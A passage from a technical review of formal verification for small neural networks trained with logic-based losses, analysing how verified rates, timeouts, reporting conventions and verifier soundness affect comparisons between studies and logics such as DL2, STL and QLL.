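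Attack scores and verified scores in published tables are not always directly comparable. Casadio and colleagues attacked networks with 100 hidden units but verified networks with 30, to make verification feasible with Marabou. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues computed attack scores on the test set and verified scores on a fixed random subset of it, so a gap of a few points between the two could come from the choice of images. The networks in the 2024 comparison were trained with a radius of 0.4 and verified at five radii from 0.1 to 0.4. A verified rate at 0.1 could exceed an attack score at 0.4 without contradiction, because the smaller box contains fewer possible counterexamples.

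### Unknown verdicts and the denominator

Suppose a verifier checks 100 regions for network A. It proves the property on 40, refutes it on 20 and times out on the other 40. The verified rate is 40% of all regions, or 67% of the regions that the verifier decided. The true rate is at most 80%, which would require the property to hold in every region where the verifier timed out. The table adds two more invented networks.

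| Network | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Share of all | Share of decided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| B | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40% | 89% | 95% |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Network B has as many proofs as A, but its proved share of decided regions is 22 percentage points higher because the verifier timed out on 15 more regions and refuted the property in 15 fewer. Network C has 50% more proofs than A but a lower proved share of decided regions. Dividing proofs by decided regions assumes that the property holds about as often in the unknown regions as in the decided ones, and there is no general reason to expect that.

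Training with a logic loss can plausibly raise the share of decided regions that are verified, even if the verifier proves nothing new. Training against an attack removes the counterexamples that are easy to find, so a region that the verifier used to refute within a second may become one that it can neither refute nor prove in the time allowed. That region no longer counts as decided, and the verified share rises. Training can also make a network easier to analyse, for instance by reducing the number of unstable ReLUs. The verifier may then decide more regions, and the share falls if enough of the extra verdicts are refutations.

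An attack can narrow the range left by the unknown regions. If it finds counterexamples in 20 of A's 40 unknown regions, the upper limit falls from 80% to 60%. Attack-based satisfaction is also 60%, assuming the attack succeeds in the 20 refuted regions too. The 67% computed from decided regions is higher than attack-based satisfaction, which is impossible for a true verified rate.

The effect also appears in real data. For Kaulen's benchmark of verifiable image classifiers, Ladner and colleagues list results on 10,000 test regions per network. Two of the networks share a data set and a radius of 2/255 but differ in width. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0% of the regions with the narrower network and timed out on 6.6%. With the wider network, it proved robustness for 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. Among decided regions, the rates are 70.7% and 70.4%, so the narrower network's lead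 shrinks from almost six points to 0.3. If every timed-out region were robust, the rates would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

The 2024 comparison leaves timeouts out of the denominator. It prints raw counts beside most of the rates, so readers can recalculate those rates with timeouts included. In its verification table, the number of decided regions ranges from 293 to 500 out of 500. The 2026 experiments report proved and unknown regions as separate shares of all regions. This convention is better because readers can work out the refuted share and the upper limit on the proved share.

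### Satisfaction and correct predictions

Verified accuracy is the share of test points that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the property. It can be much lower than verified satisfaction. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input has 100% verified satisfaction for standard robustness, but only 10% verified accuracy if there are ten equally common classes.

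Counting only proofs around correctly classified images doesn't change the verified success rate for classification robustness, because a misclassified image already fails that property. It can lower the rate for strong classification robustness on logits. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the 2026 networks trained with QLL classified 86.7% of the test images correctly, while Marabou proved this property for 99.0% of the regions it checked. Unless the checked images were unusually easy, roughly one region in eight had a proof around an image the network misclassifies.

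Flinkow and colleagues (2026) rank networks by the product of prediction accuracy and verified satisfaction. This product equals verified accuracy only if the two are statistically independent. With an accuracy of 85% and a verified satisfaction of 50%, for example, the product is 42.5%, but verified accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 50%. For classification robustness, verified accuracy would be exactly 50%, so the product penalises the network twice for its misclassified images.

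### Many small regions or one large one

A verified rate for an image classifier is an average over properties, one for each test image. If the test images are a random sample of the images the network will be given, the rate estimates how often a proof would succeed around a new image. It does not guarantee anything about a particular new image.

A property of a controller usually covers one fixed region, and the verdict is a single yes, no or unknown. An unknown verdict can't count as partial success, since a counterexample may lie in the part of the region the verifier did not finish checking. The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 pairs of a network and a property, with four properties checked on each of 45 networks and six more on one network each. A tool's success rate is the percentage of these pairs it proves, so a rate of 90% does not show that the aircraft is safe in 90% of situations.

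The success rate can also be calculated over training runs. If a researcher trains a controller with five random seeds and the verifier proves the property for three of the resulting networks, the 60% rate describes the training method's reliability. Each of the three networks is still fully verified for that property, and the user can deploy one and discard the rest.

### What a comparable report states

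VNN-COMP has detailed reporting rules, but it compares verifiers on fixed networks, whereas research on logic losses uses a fixed verifier to compare networks. VNN-COMP rewards proofs and counterexamples equally, so a verifier's total reflects how many instances it resolved, while verified satisfaction counts only proofs. Instances with an unknown verdict remain in the benchmark, which corresponds to using all regions as the denominator.

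The competition's test regions are also deliberately unrepresentative. For one image benchmark, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed the regions that a basic bounding method could already prove. Kaulen chose 60 regions by how long they had taken to verify. Of these, 18 (30%) had timed out earlier, compared with only 5% of the 60,000 regions they came from. A low success rate on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often the networks satisfy their properties.

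Two studies of logic losses are comparable only if both report the following.

- The time limit and the hardware. Flinkow and colleagues used the same 30-second limit in 2024 as in 2026. Some tools use a good part of such a limit before they begin: Ladner and colleagues measured start-up times between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds, and VNN-COMP adjusts its limits to compensate.
- The number of test points and how the researchers chose them. Casadio and colleagues verified 200 images, so each image is worth half a percentage point, and the 1.5% they reported for an ordinary network is three images. At a rate near 50%, the standard error from sampling alone is 3.5 points with 200 images and 2.2 points with 500. The 2026 paper does not give the size of its subset, although nearly all its averages for the two larger image sets would fit 100 images.
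- The radius used in training and the radius used in verification. The 2026 experiments verify at the training radius and at half of it, which helps to distinguish a network that narrowly fails from one that is not robust at all.
- The number of random seeds and the spread between them. One verified rate in the 2026 experiments has a standard deviation of 23 points over five seeds. A single run could easily reverse a ranking when the spread is that large, and the 2024 verification table gives only one result per logic.
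- How the researchers chose the training epoch. For the attack experiments of 2024, Flinkow and colleagues reported the result with the highest product of prediction accuracy and attack-based satisfaction near the end of training. They measured both on the test set, so the same images helped to choose the result and then supplied the score, which biases it upwards. This rule can also favour an epoch at which the attack happened to fail. A separate validation set would remove the bias from reusing the test images.
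- The exact version of the verifier and its settings. VNN-COMP publishes the code version of most entries. Versions matter because the tools improve quickly: according to Kaulen and colleagues, a technique that the alpha-beta-CROWN team added in 2025 cut total running time by more than half on one type of control problem. Under a fixed time limit, a faster version can turn unknown verdicts into proofs without any change to the network.

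### Can the verdicts be trusted?

A "proved" verdict is much harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Verified satisfaction counts only "proved" verdicts. VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to output a proof that another program could check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

When two tools disagree, the competition requires the one that reports a violation to prove it. The organisers therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the right answer. One benchmark supplies known answers by encoding 100 logic puzzles as networks, half of them solvable and half not. *SoundnessBench* (2024) instead trains networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and to be robust almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks miss those points. It contains 206 hidden counterexamples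 in 26 networks, and any verifier that reports a proof of robustness for a region containing one of these counterexamples has a bug.

Hidden counterexamples are a particular concern for logic losses. Training against an attack removes the counterexamples that the attack can find, and those that remain are likely to resemble the ones in SoundnessBench. An ordinary network has many counterexamples that are easy to find. If a verifier wrongly reports proofs when counterexamples are hard to find, it would therefore inflate the logic-trained network's score more than the baseline's. Researchers can partly guard against this by running a different, stronger attack on every region counted as proved.

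The competition's error counts include other errors as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool with 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in 2026, had a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its search of sampled points suggests that no violation exists, and its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". A verified rate from such a tool would be an attack-based score.

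Rounding causes a different problem. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that fell outside the stated limits, as long as it was within a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the input region, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for refuting the enlarged version. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

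Rounding also affects proofs, since most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. A deployed network's output can depend on the order of its operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0 when computed left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the deployed network's output. They also built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a particular computing environment. These networks misled every verifier they tested.

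Verifying the program code itself would in principle close this gap, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers scale poorly to large networks, so practitioners instead rely on infinite-precision models or on testing alone.

Szász and colleagues designed their networks as deliberate attacks, so these networks do not suggest that a logic loss produces anything similar by accident. Researchers can allow for ordinary rounding errors by verifying a slightly stricter property, for example that the true class leads by at least 0.001, as long as the margin exceeds the deployed network's rounding error.

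## Verified success with and without a logic loss

Adding a logic loss to training can greatly increase the number of regions in which a verifier proves a property. In the experiments described here, the gains are largest when the verified property is weaker than the one used in training, because either the box is smaller or the formula is less strict. The most detailed comparison with a baseline is the verification experiment in Flinkow and colleagues' 2024 study comparing logics, published in *Science of Computer Programming* in 2025.

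### A digit classifier verified at five radii

The experiment used MNIST, a standard data set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Flinkow and colleagues kept the network small so that Marabou could analyse it. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image (4 in the first layer and 8 in the second), then a layer of 16 ReLUs and an output layer with one logit per digit. They trained one version with the prediction loss alone, one with DL2 and one with fuzzy logic. One fuzzy version was enough because the property contains only one comparison, and the fuzzy logics in the paper all use the same rule for comparisons.

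The property was strong classification robustness with a radius of 0.4 and a threshold of 3:

$$\forall x:\; \|x-\hat x\|_\infty \le 0.4 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)_c \ge 3.$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any one pixel. Pixel values for this data set usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white. On that scale, a radius of 0.4 lets a black pixel become almost mid-grey.

For a true-class logit y, the DL2 loss is max(3 − y, 0), and the fuzzy loss is that value divided by 3 + |y|. A logit of 2 gives losses of 1 and 0.2, a logit of −2 gives 5 and 1, and a logit of −10 gives 13 and 1. The fuzzy loss is 1 for every negative logit, so it has no gradient there, which is the flaw in this comparison rule described earlier. Between 0 and 3, the gradients of both losses act to increase the logit, and both losses are zero once it reaches 3.

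During training, AutoPGD searched each box for the worst point, and GradNorm adjusted the weights of the two losses so that they trained at similar rates. For verification, the researchers chose 500 of the 10,000 test images at random and tried five radii, from 0.1 to the training radius of 0.4. They ran Marabou through Vehicle with a limit of 30 seconds per image, and the whole experiment took almost 19 hours.

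The published rates leave out timeouts, but the raw counts beside them are enough to recalculate the rates with timeouts included. Each cell below gives the number of regions proved, refuted and timed out, in that order.

| Radius | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195, 196, 109 | 495, 1, 4 | 498, 1, 1 |
| 0.2 | 3, 441, 56 | 384, 29, 87 | 368, 29, 103 |
| 0.3 | 0, 500, 0 | 183, 148, 169 | 157, 144, 199 |
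| 0.35 | 0, 500, 0 | 117, 228, 155 | 84, 225, 191 |
| 0.4 | 0, 500, 0 | 73, 283, 144 | 27, 266, 207 |

The gain is largest at a radius of 0.2, half the training radius, where Marabou proved the property for 384 images with the DL2 network and 3 with the baseline. At the training radius, it proved the property for 73 images with DL2, 27 with fuzzy logic and none with the baseline.

Timeouts cannot explain the gain, even if the property held in every region where Marabou timed out on the baseline and in none where it timed out on the DL2 network. In that case, the baseline would satisfy the property in 304 regions at radius 0.1, compared with 495 for DL2, and in 59 regions at radius 0.2, compared with 384. At radii of 0.3 and above, Marabou found a counterexample for every image on the baseline, so there were no timeouts.

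Timeouts change the size of the published rates, almost always in favour of the networks trained with a logic loss. The next table compares each published rate with the share of all 500 regions that were verified.

| Radius | Baseline, published | Baseline, of 500 | DL2, published | DL2, of 500 | Fuzzy, published | Fuzzy, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.87% | 39.0% | 99.80% | 99.0% | 99.80% | 99.6% |
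| 0.2 | 0.68% | 0.6% | 92.98% | 76.8% | 92.70% | 73.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 55.29% | 36.6% | 52.16% | 31.4% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 0% | 33.91% | 23.4% | 27.18% | 16.8% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 20.51% | 14.6% | 9.22% | 5.4% |

At radius 0.3, Marabou proved the property for 36.6% of the images with the DL2 network, although the published rate suggests that it holds for more than half. The true share could be as high as 70.4%, depending on the 169 regions that timed out. At radius 0.4, the possible range is 14.6% to 43.4% for DL2 and 5.4% to 46.8% for fuzzy logic. The DL2 range lies entirely within the fuzzy logic range, so DL2's published lead at that radius does not establish which network satisfies the property more often.

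Each rate also comes from a single run. The 76-point gain at radius 0.2 is probably too large to be due to chance, even if results vary as much as in the 2026 experiments, where the standard deviation was 23 points. But the 5.4% rate at radius 0.4 could easily be close to zero or several times higher in another run.

Prediction accuracy was 96.50% for the baseline, 93.07% for DL2 and 94.87% for fuzzy logic. The DL2 network misclassified about twice as many test images as the baseline. The paper does not report how many of the proofs are for correctly classified images, so it gives no verified accuracy.

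In a one-page summary of the paper, Flinkow and colleagues conclude that this kind of training "yields some formal guarantees but fails to establish strong ones". This fairly describes the results at the training radius. Both logic-trained networks reached 100% attack-based satisfaction, but Marabou found counterexamples in more than half of the 500 regions at radius 0.4. At radius 0.1, nearly every region has a proof, but the property guarantees much less than its name suggests.

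### Why this property is easy to satisfy

A network can satisfy a threshold on the true class's logit by raising all its logits together. Suppose someone adds a constant K to each of the ten biases in the output layer. Softmax then gives exactly the same probabilities as before:

$$\frac{e^{y_c+K}}{\sum_i e^{y_i+K}} = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}}.$$

The predictions, accuracy and cross-entropy loss stay the same, but the property now requires only that the original logit be at least 3 − K. Because pixel values are bounded, the logits have a lower bound, so a large enough K makes the property true for every image at every radius. Simple interval bounds would then be enough to prove it.

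Applied to the baseline, this edit would raise its number of proofs at radius 0.4 from 0 to 500 without changing any predictions. The network would be just as easy to fool, because a small change to an image could still raise another class's logit above the true class's. A proof of this property therefore gives no assurance about the predicted label unless the other logits are known to stay low.

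Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use it to explain why the baseline scored 79.68% under attack without being trained for the property. They suggest also requiring every other class's logit to stay below the threshold. Raising all the logits together would then no longer help, and the property would imply that the label is stable. They did not verify this version because it needs ten verification queries per image instead of one.

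The networks evidently did not use the shortcut fully, because Marabou would otherwise have proved far more at radius 0.4. A plausible reason is that both losses are zero once the logit reaches 3. By the end of training, the attack no longer found violations, so the logic losses stopped pushing the logits up. The remaining violations were at points the attack did not reach. Training with a threshold of 5 and verifying a threshold of 3 would test this explanation directly, but the paper does not include that experiment. The 2026 results of Flinkow and colleagues are consistent with the explanation. On this kind of property, networks trained with logics that keep rewarding a higher logit past the threshold had many more proofs than networks trained with DL2.

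Satisfying the property does not require any loss of accuracy, because the baseline edited with the shortcut would satisfy it with its accuracy unchanged. The drop of 1.6 to 3.4 points must come from how training reached the threshold at the attack points, or from ordinary variation between runs.

A better test would have been standard robustness, which limits how far the output can move. Adding a constant to every logit does not help a network satisfy this property, because the constant cancels in f(x) − f(x̂). Flinkow and colleagues trained other networks for standard robustness but could not verify it with their tools. They explain that it involves two executions of the network, one on the original image and one on the changed image, while an ordinary property involves only one.

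For a fixed test image, there is a way around this difficulty. The output f(x̂) is then a known list of numbers, which anyone can compute before verification. The property becomes a lower and an upper limit on each output of a single execution:

$$f(\hat x)_i - \delta \;\le\; f(x)_i \;\le\; f(\hat x)_i + \delta \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

The paper's version of standard robustness applies to probabilities, so Marabou's lack of support for softmax would still have been an obstacle. Casadio and colleagues had already obtained verified results for standard robustness with Marabou on networks without softmax.

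### Verifying a weaker property than the one trained for

Casadio and colleagues trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST and four on a reduced set of German traffic signs with ten classes. One network in each group used only the prediction loss. The other three added a DL2 loss for strong classification robustness, standard robustness or Lipschitz robustness. Each network had a single hidden layer of 30 ReLUs, and the radius was 0.1 in both training and verification. The table gives the percentage of test images, out of a nominal 200 per data set, for which Marabou verified each property.

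| Property in the logic loss | Classification robustness, clothing | Standard robustness, clothing | Classification robustness, signs | Standard robustness, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Training for standard robustness raised the verified rate for that property from 0.5% to 65.8% on clothing and from 0% to 24% on traffic signs. Training for Lipschitz robustness raised it further, to 100% and 97%. Much of the difference comes from the parameters. The Lipschitz loss penalised the network if the output moved more than 10 times as far as the input. With a radius of 0.1, that limits the output to moving by 1, while the standard robustness property that Marabou checked allowed it to move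 by 10. The Lipschitz networks were therefore trained towards a limit at least ten times stricter than the one they had to meet.

This resembles the digit experiment, in which networks trained at a radius of 0.4 did much better at 0.2. In both cases, a network that falls short of its training target can still satisfy an easier property by a comfortable margin, which leaves room for looseness in a verifier's bounds. Neither paper tests whether a stricter target is the best use of training effort. In the digit experiment, for example, the natural comparison would be a network trained and verified at radius 0.2.

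Marabou did not verify Lipschitz robustness on any image for any of the eight networks, including the two trained for it. Casadio and colleagues conclude that verifiers such as Marabou cannot yet feasibly check properties this strong. Marabou may have refuted the property or run out of time, and the paper does not distinguish between the two.

The denominator was apparently not always 200. With 200 images, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5, but one reported figure is 65.8%. That figure would fit 131 proofs among 199 images, for example, if the researchers had left out one region without a verdict. Other combinations would also fit, so the size of any omission is unknown.

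Because these networks output unnormalised scores, training can also improve standard robustness by shrinking the scores. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes the output move only a tenth as far for the same change in input, while the predicted class stays the same for every image. The prediction loss penalises this because smaller scores mean less confident predictions, but the logic loss rewards it. Some of the rise to 100% could therefore reflect smaller scores instead of more stable predictions.

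Classification robustness compares scores at the same input, so neither shortcut, adding a constant to every score or dividing every score by a positive number, affects whether it holds. The Lipschitz network still did much better than the baseline on clothing, with 68 images verified out of 200 against 3. On traffic signs the gain was small, with 9 images against 1. The clothing result is the strongest evidence in the paper that a logic loss made correct predictions provably stable, though it comes from one network. Casadio and colleagues point out that their theory does not predict this result, because Lipschitz robustness does not imply classification robustness.

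Training for strong classification robustness raised the verified rate for classification robustness by only half a percentage point on each data set, or one image out of 200. A difference that small could easily be chance, though Casadio and colleagues describe it as a real but much smaller improvement. A likely reason for the weak effect is their threshold of 0.52, which guarantees the predicted class only when the scores are probabilities. These networks produced unnormalised scores. Marabou did not check strong classification robustness itself, so the result does not conflict with the large gains for that property in the digit experiment.

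Casadio and colleagues report accuracy only for larger versions of the networks, with 100 hidden units, which they attacked but did not verify. On clothing, these versions reached 88.2% accuracy for the baseline, 88.2% with the standard robustness loss and 86.6% with the Lipschitz loss. If the smaller networks behaved the same way, the gains came with little or no drop in accuracy.

### Comparisons that produced no proofs

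Ślusarz and colleagues also compared training with and without a logic loss, but did not run a verifier. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST for standard robustness with several logics, varied the weight of the logic loss relative to the prediction loss, and plotted accuracy and "constraint satisfaction" against that weight. They measured constraint satisfaction by random sampling, whereas in the 2024 comparison and in Casadio and colleagues' paper the term refers to verified results.

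Ślusarz and colleagues also sampled random points instead of searching for worst-case ones in these experiments, which they call preliminary. They report that the results broadly match earlier trends and leave a thorough study to future work. Because random points rarely expose violations in images with 784 pixels, these results are very weak evidence of how many regions a verifier could prove. Their main contribution to this question was building the translation from logic to loss into Vehicle, the language that Flinkow and colleagues later used to verify networks.

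Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried to verify networks trained with and without a logic loss, but failed. Their network steers a small camera-equipped robot along a track made of Lego road plates. It takes a 112 × 112 greyscale image and predicts the coordinates of the path's centre. They collected 385 images and trained one version with mean squared error alone. They trained the other with an added Gödel logic loss for standard robustness, which is meant to ensure that a small change to the image moves the predicted point only slightly.

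The version trained with the logic loss satisfied the property much more often under attack. The researchers then tried six verification tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN was not suitable without modification, because the network predicts coordinates instead of choosing a class. They ran four others through DNNV, which gives several verifiers a common interface. Reluplex and BaB could not handle some of the network's operations, nnenum stopped with an error, and ERAN returned "unknown" after about five seconds.

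The sixth tool, NNV, computed bounds on the predicted coordinates for one example image. With a change of at most 0.001 per pixel on a normalised scale, the horizontal bounds were 9 to 107 for the ordinary network and 8 to 107 for the network trained with the logic loss. The vertical bounds were 19 to 97 and 15 to 97, respectively. With a change of up to 0.01, the bounds for both networks covered the entire image. The logic loss therefore did not tighten the bounds, which were slightly wider with it at 0.001.

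Bukhari and colleagues interpret the wide bounds as evidence that the network is sensitive to input changes. Wide bounds cannot establish this, because the bounding method may overestimate how far the output can move. If the normalised scale runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. So small a change is unlikely to move the predicted point across most of the image.

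The network's design is a more likely cause. It has about 16,000 ReLUs, compared with 30 in the networks that Casadio and colleagues verified. It also has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, and a final tanh function, which squeezes the output into a fixed range. Many verifiers handle these operations poorly or do not support them at all. A logic loss changes a network's weights but not its layers, so it cannot remove an unsupported operation.

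The comparisons that produced proofs all used small image classifiers, so their verified rates may not carry over to other kinds of input. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow and colleagues mention earlier work on language classifiers and security applications that used boxes with different limits for each coordinate. Language classifiers need such boxes because a cube around a sentence's numerical representation may contain no other valid sentence. Researchers must first decide which changes of wording the box should cover, so the verified rate depends on that choice as well as on the training method.

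### The missing comparison with adversarial training

As noted earlier, a gain over a baseline trained only with the prediction loss could come from the attack points instead of the logical formula. Ordinary adversarial training would help to separate the two effects, because it minimises the prediction loss at the attack points:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\Big[\max_{x\in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} L_{\text{pred}}(\hat y, f_\theta(x))\Big].$$

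This objective differs from training with a logic in two respects. It uses a different loss at the worst point, and it has no separate term for the original image. A controlled comparison would keep the separate term and change only the loss at the worst point:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\Big[L_{\text{pred}}(\hat y, f_\theta(\hat x)) + \lambda \max_{x\in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} L_{\text{pred}}(\hat y, f_\theta(x))\Big].$$

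Both networks would use the same rule for λ and the same number of attack steps and restarts. Any difference in verified satisfaction could then be attributed to the logical formula, apart from variation between runs.

None of the comparisons above verifies an adversarially trained network. Flinkow and colleagues state that the baseline in the 2026 experiments leaves out adversarial training. Casadio and colleagues came closest, since they trained networks adversarially and tested them with attacks, but they did not verify them. In those tests, adversarial training protected best against violations of standard and strong classification robustness, followed by the Lipschitz loss.

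That result suggests a logic loss may add little for ordinary robustness, but the comparison was uneven. The logic loss had a weight of 0.2, against 1 for the prediction loss on the original images, whereas the adversarial training objective used only the attack points. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy more, to 85.1% on clothing and 83.5% on traffic signs, compared with 88.2% and 92.4% for the baselines.

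In 2023, in an earlier version of the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues applied the logic losses only to images already in the training set, without an attack. They later wrote that the constraints had no major impact on learning because the data did not necessarily contain enough counterexamples. The extended version added attack points, and training with a logic then usually improved satisfaction under attack, although four of the eight logics scored below the baseline on one set of small photographs. The researchers also changed how they balanced the losses, so the attack may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a logic loss seems to need an attack to be effective, so it is more important to know what the attack achieves without the logic.

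Whether adversarial training is a fair control depends on the property being verified. Cross-entropy does not change when all the logits increase by the same amount, so adversarial training gives the network no incentive to raise the true class's logit above 3. An adversarially trained network could keep the correct label throughout every box and still fail to meet the threshold in the digit experiment. A logic loss would do better in that comparison because it was the only loss that included the threshold.

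Classification robustness allows a fairer comparison, because both methods then aim to keep the true class ranked highest. QLL nearly supplies the control already, since its loss for this property is, as derived earlier, ordinary cross-entropy at the attack point, up to a rescaling of the logits. If QLL leads to more proofs of classification robustness than the other logics, that is therefore also evidence for a form of adversarial training.

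## Which logic gives the most verified properties

QLL led to the most proofs in the only head-to-head test that includes it, but its lead ranged from very large to zero depending on the property. In that test, from May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained small networks with seven logics (DL2, Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product, Yager, STL and QLL) and ran the Marabou verifier on them. They conclude that QLL "consistently performs better than any other differentiable logic". Their results support this for classification robustness and for a property about clothing, but STL did equally well on two other properties.

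The researchers trained networks on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and 340 colour photographs of dice, which they took and labelled by hand. Each photograph shows three faces of a die, and the network has to identify all three. Every network had two small convolutional layers, a ReLU layer and an output layer. All the logics used the same learning rate, the same rule for balancing the two losses and, within each data set, the same attack budget. For each logic, the researchers trained five networks from different random seeds and gave Marabou 30 seconds to verify each region.

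### Classification robustness

This property requires the true class to keep the highest score throughout the box. The MNIST networks were trained with a radius of 0.2, and Marabou checked them at radii of 0.2 and 0.1. Values here and in the later tables are percentages averaged over the seeds, with standard deviations where the spread matters.

| Logic | Accuracy | Proved at 0.2 | Unknown at 0.2 | Proved at 0.1 | Unknown at 0.1 |
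|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 | 38.6 ± 40.9 | 12.2 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Yager, r = 2 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 ± 2.6 | 23.4 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 | 88.2 ± 2.7 | 0.8 |

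Timeouts cannot change the order of the averages at 0.2. Even if the property held in every region that Marabou left unknown for DL2, DL2's average would be 36.8%, still below the 46.0% that Marabou proved for QLL. For the fuzzy logics, Marabou found a counterexample in at least 99% of the regions, which leaves at most 1% unknown.

DL2's average of 10.4% comes almost entirely from one of its five runs. The standard deviation of 21.6 is only possible if one network reached about 49% and the other four totalled about three percentage points. DL2's best network was therefore slightly better than QLL's average one, so DL2 can produce a network that Marabou can verify, but it rarely does.

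Five runs with this much spread are weak evidence for the exact size of QLL's lead at 0.2, where the 36-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error. The results at 0.1 are more convincing because QLL's runs vary little. Their mean of 88.2% and standard deviation of 2.7 imply that none of the five fell below 83%. On Fashion-MNIST, also at a radius of 0.2, QLL reached 23.2 ± 9.6%, and Marabou verified no properties for the baseline, DL2 or STL.

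QLL did best here, but its loss on this property is nearly the same as that of ordinary adversarial training, so the result also favors adversarial training. The experiment had no adversarially trained control, so it cannot show whether QLL's rescaling of the logits at p = 5 helps.

STL had to use a slightly different version of the formula, for the reason given earlier.

### Clothing and footwear

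The second property allows mistaking a shirt for a coat but not for a sneaker. It requires a garment's score to stay at or above all three footwear scores, and a shoe's score to stay at or above all five clothing scores. Flinkow and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and tried four settings each for STL and QLL.

| Logic | Accuracy | Proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.4 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 |
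| DL2 | 86.9 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| STL, ν = 1 | 87.0 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 34.4 |
| STL, ν = 2 | 87.0 | 27.2 ± 15.0 | 35.4 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 87.2 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 |
| STL, ν = 10 | 87.1 | 26.6 ± 11.7 | 34.8 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 |
| QLL, p = 2 | 84.9 | 90.4 ± 12.6 | 8.2 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |
| QLL, p = 10 | 85.3 | 88.0 ± 11.4 | 10.4 |

QLL's advantage is clearest here. Every setting of QLL beats every setting of STL by at least almost 60 points, and DL2 would reach at most 67.6% even if all its unknown regions satisfied the property. The gap between DL2 and QLL at p = 1 is nearly eight times its standard error.

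The baseline's 19.0 ± 0.0 looks odd, because five separately trained networks should not all get exactly the same score. A likely explanation is that trousers and bags belong to neither group, so the property does not constrain those images and holds for them automatically. They make up a fifth of the Fashion-MNIST test set, so 19 in a sample of 100 would be about right. If this is right, Marabou proved the property for none of the other 81 images on the baseline networks. On those images, DL2's rate would be about 15% and QLL's about 97%, so the published figures would understate QLL's relative advantage over DL2.

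Halving the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 removes most of the other logics' shortfall. At 0.05, Marabou proved the property for 85.6% of regions with DL2, 79% to 85% with STL, over 99% with QLL and 54.0% with the baseline. Most of the regions where the DL2 networks fail at 0.1 can therefore be verified at 0.05.

### A tie that had to happen

Strong classification robustness only requires the true class's logit to stay above a threshold. The radius was 0.1 and the threshold 0.7 for the MNIST networks, and 0.2 and 0.6 for the Fashion-MNIST networks.

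| Logic | Accuracy, digits | Proved | Unknown | Accuracy, clothing | Proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 14.2 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| DL2 | 97.6 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 29.2 | 87.0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 17.8 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 97.5 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 6.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 1.0 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 97.5 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 6.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 1.0 |

STL and QLL are the same loss for this property, so their results match to the last decimal and QLL cannot outperform STL.

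The tie also shows that the experiments are repeatable. When two logics give the same loss, training from the same seeds gives the same networks, and every figure matches.

### Dice

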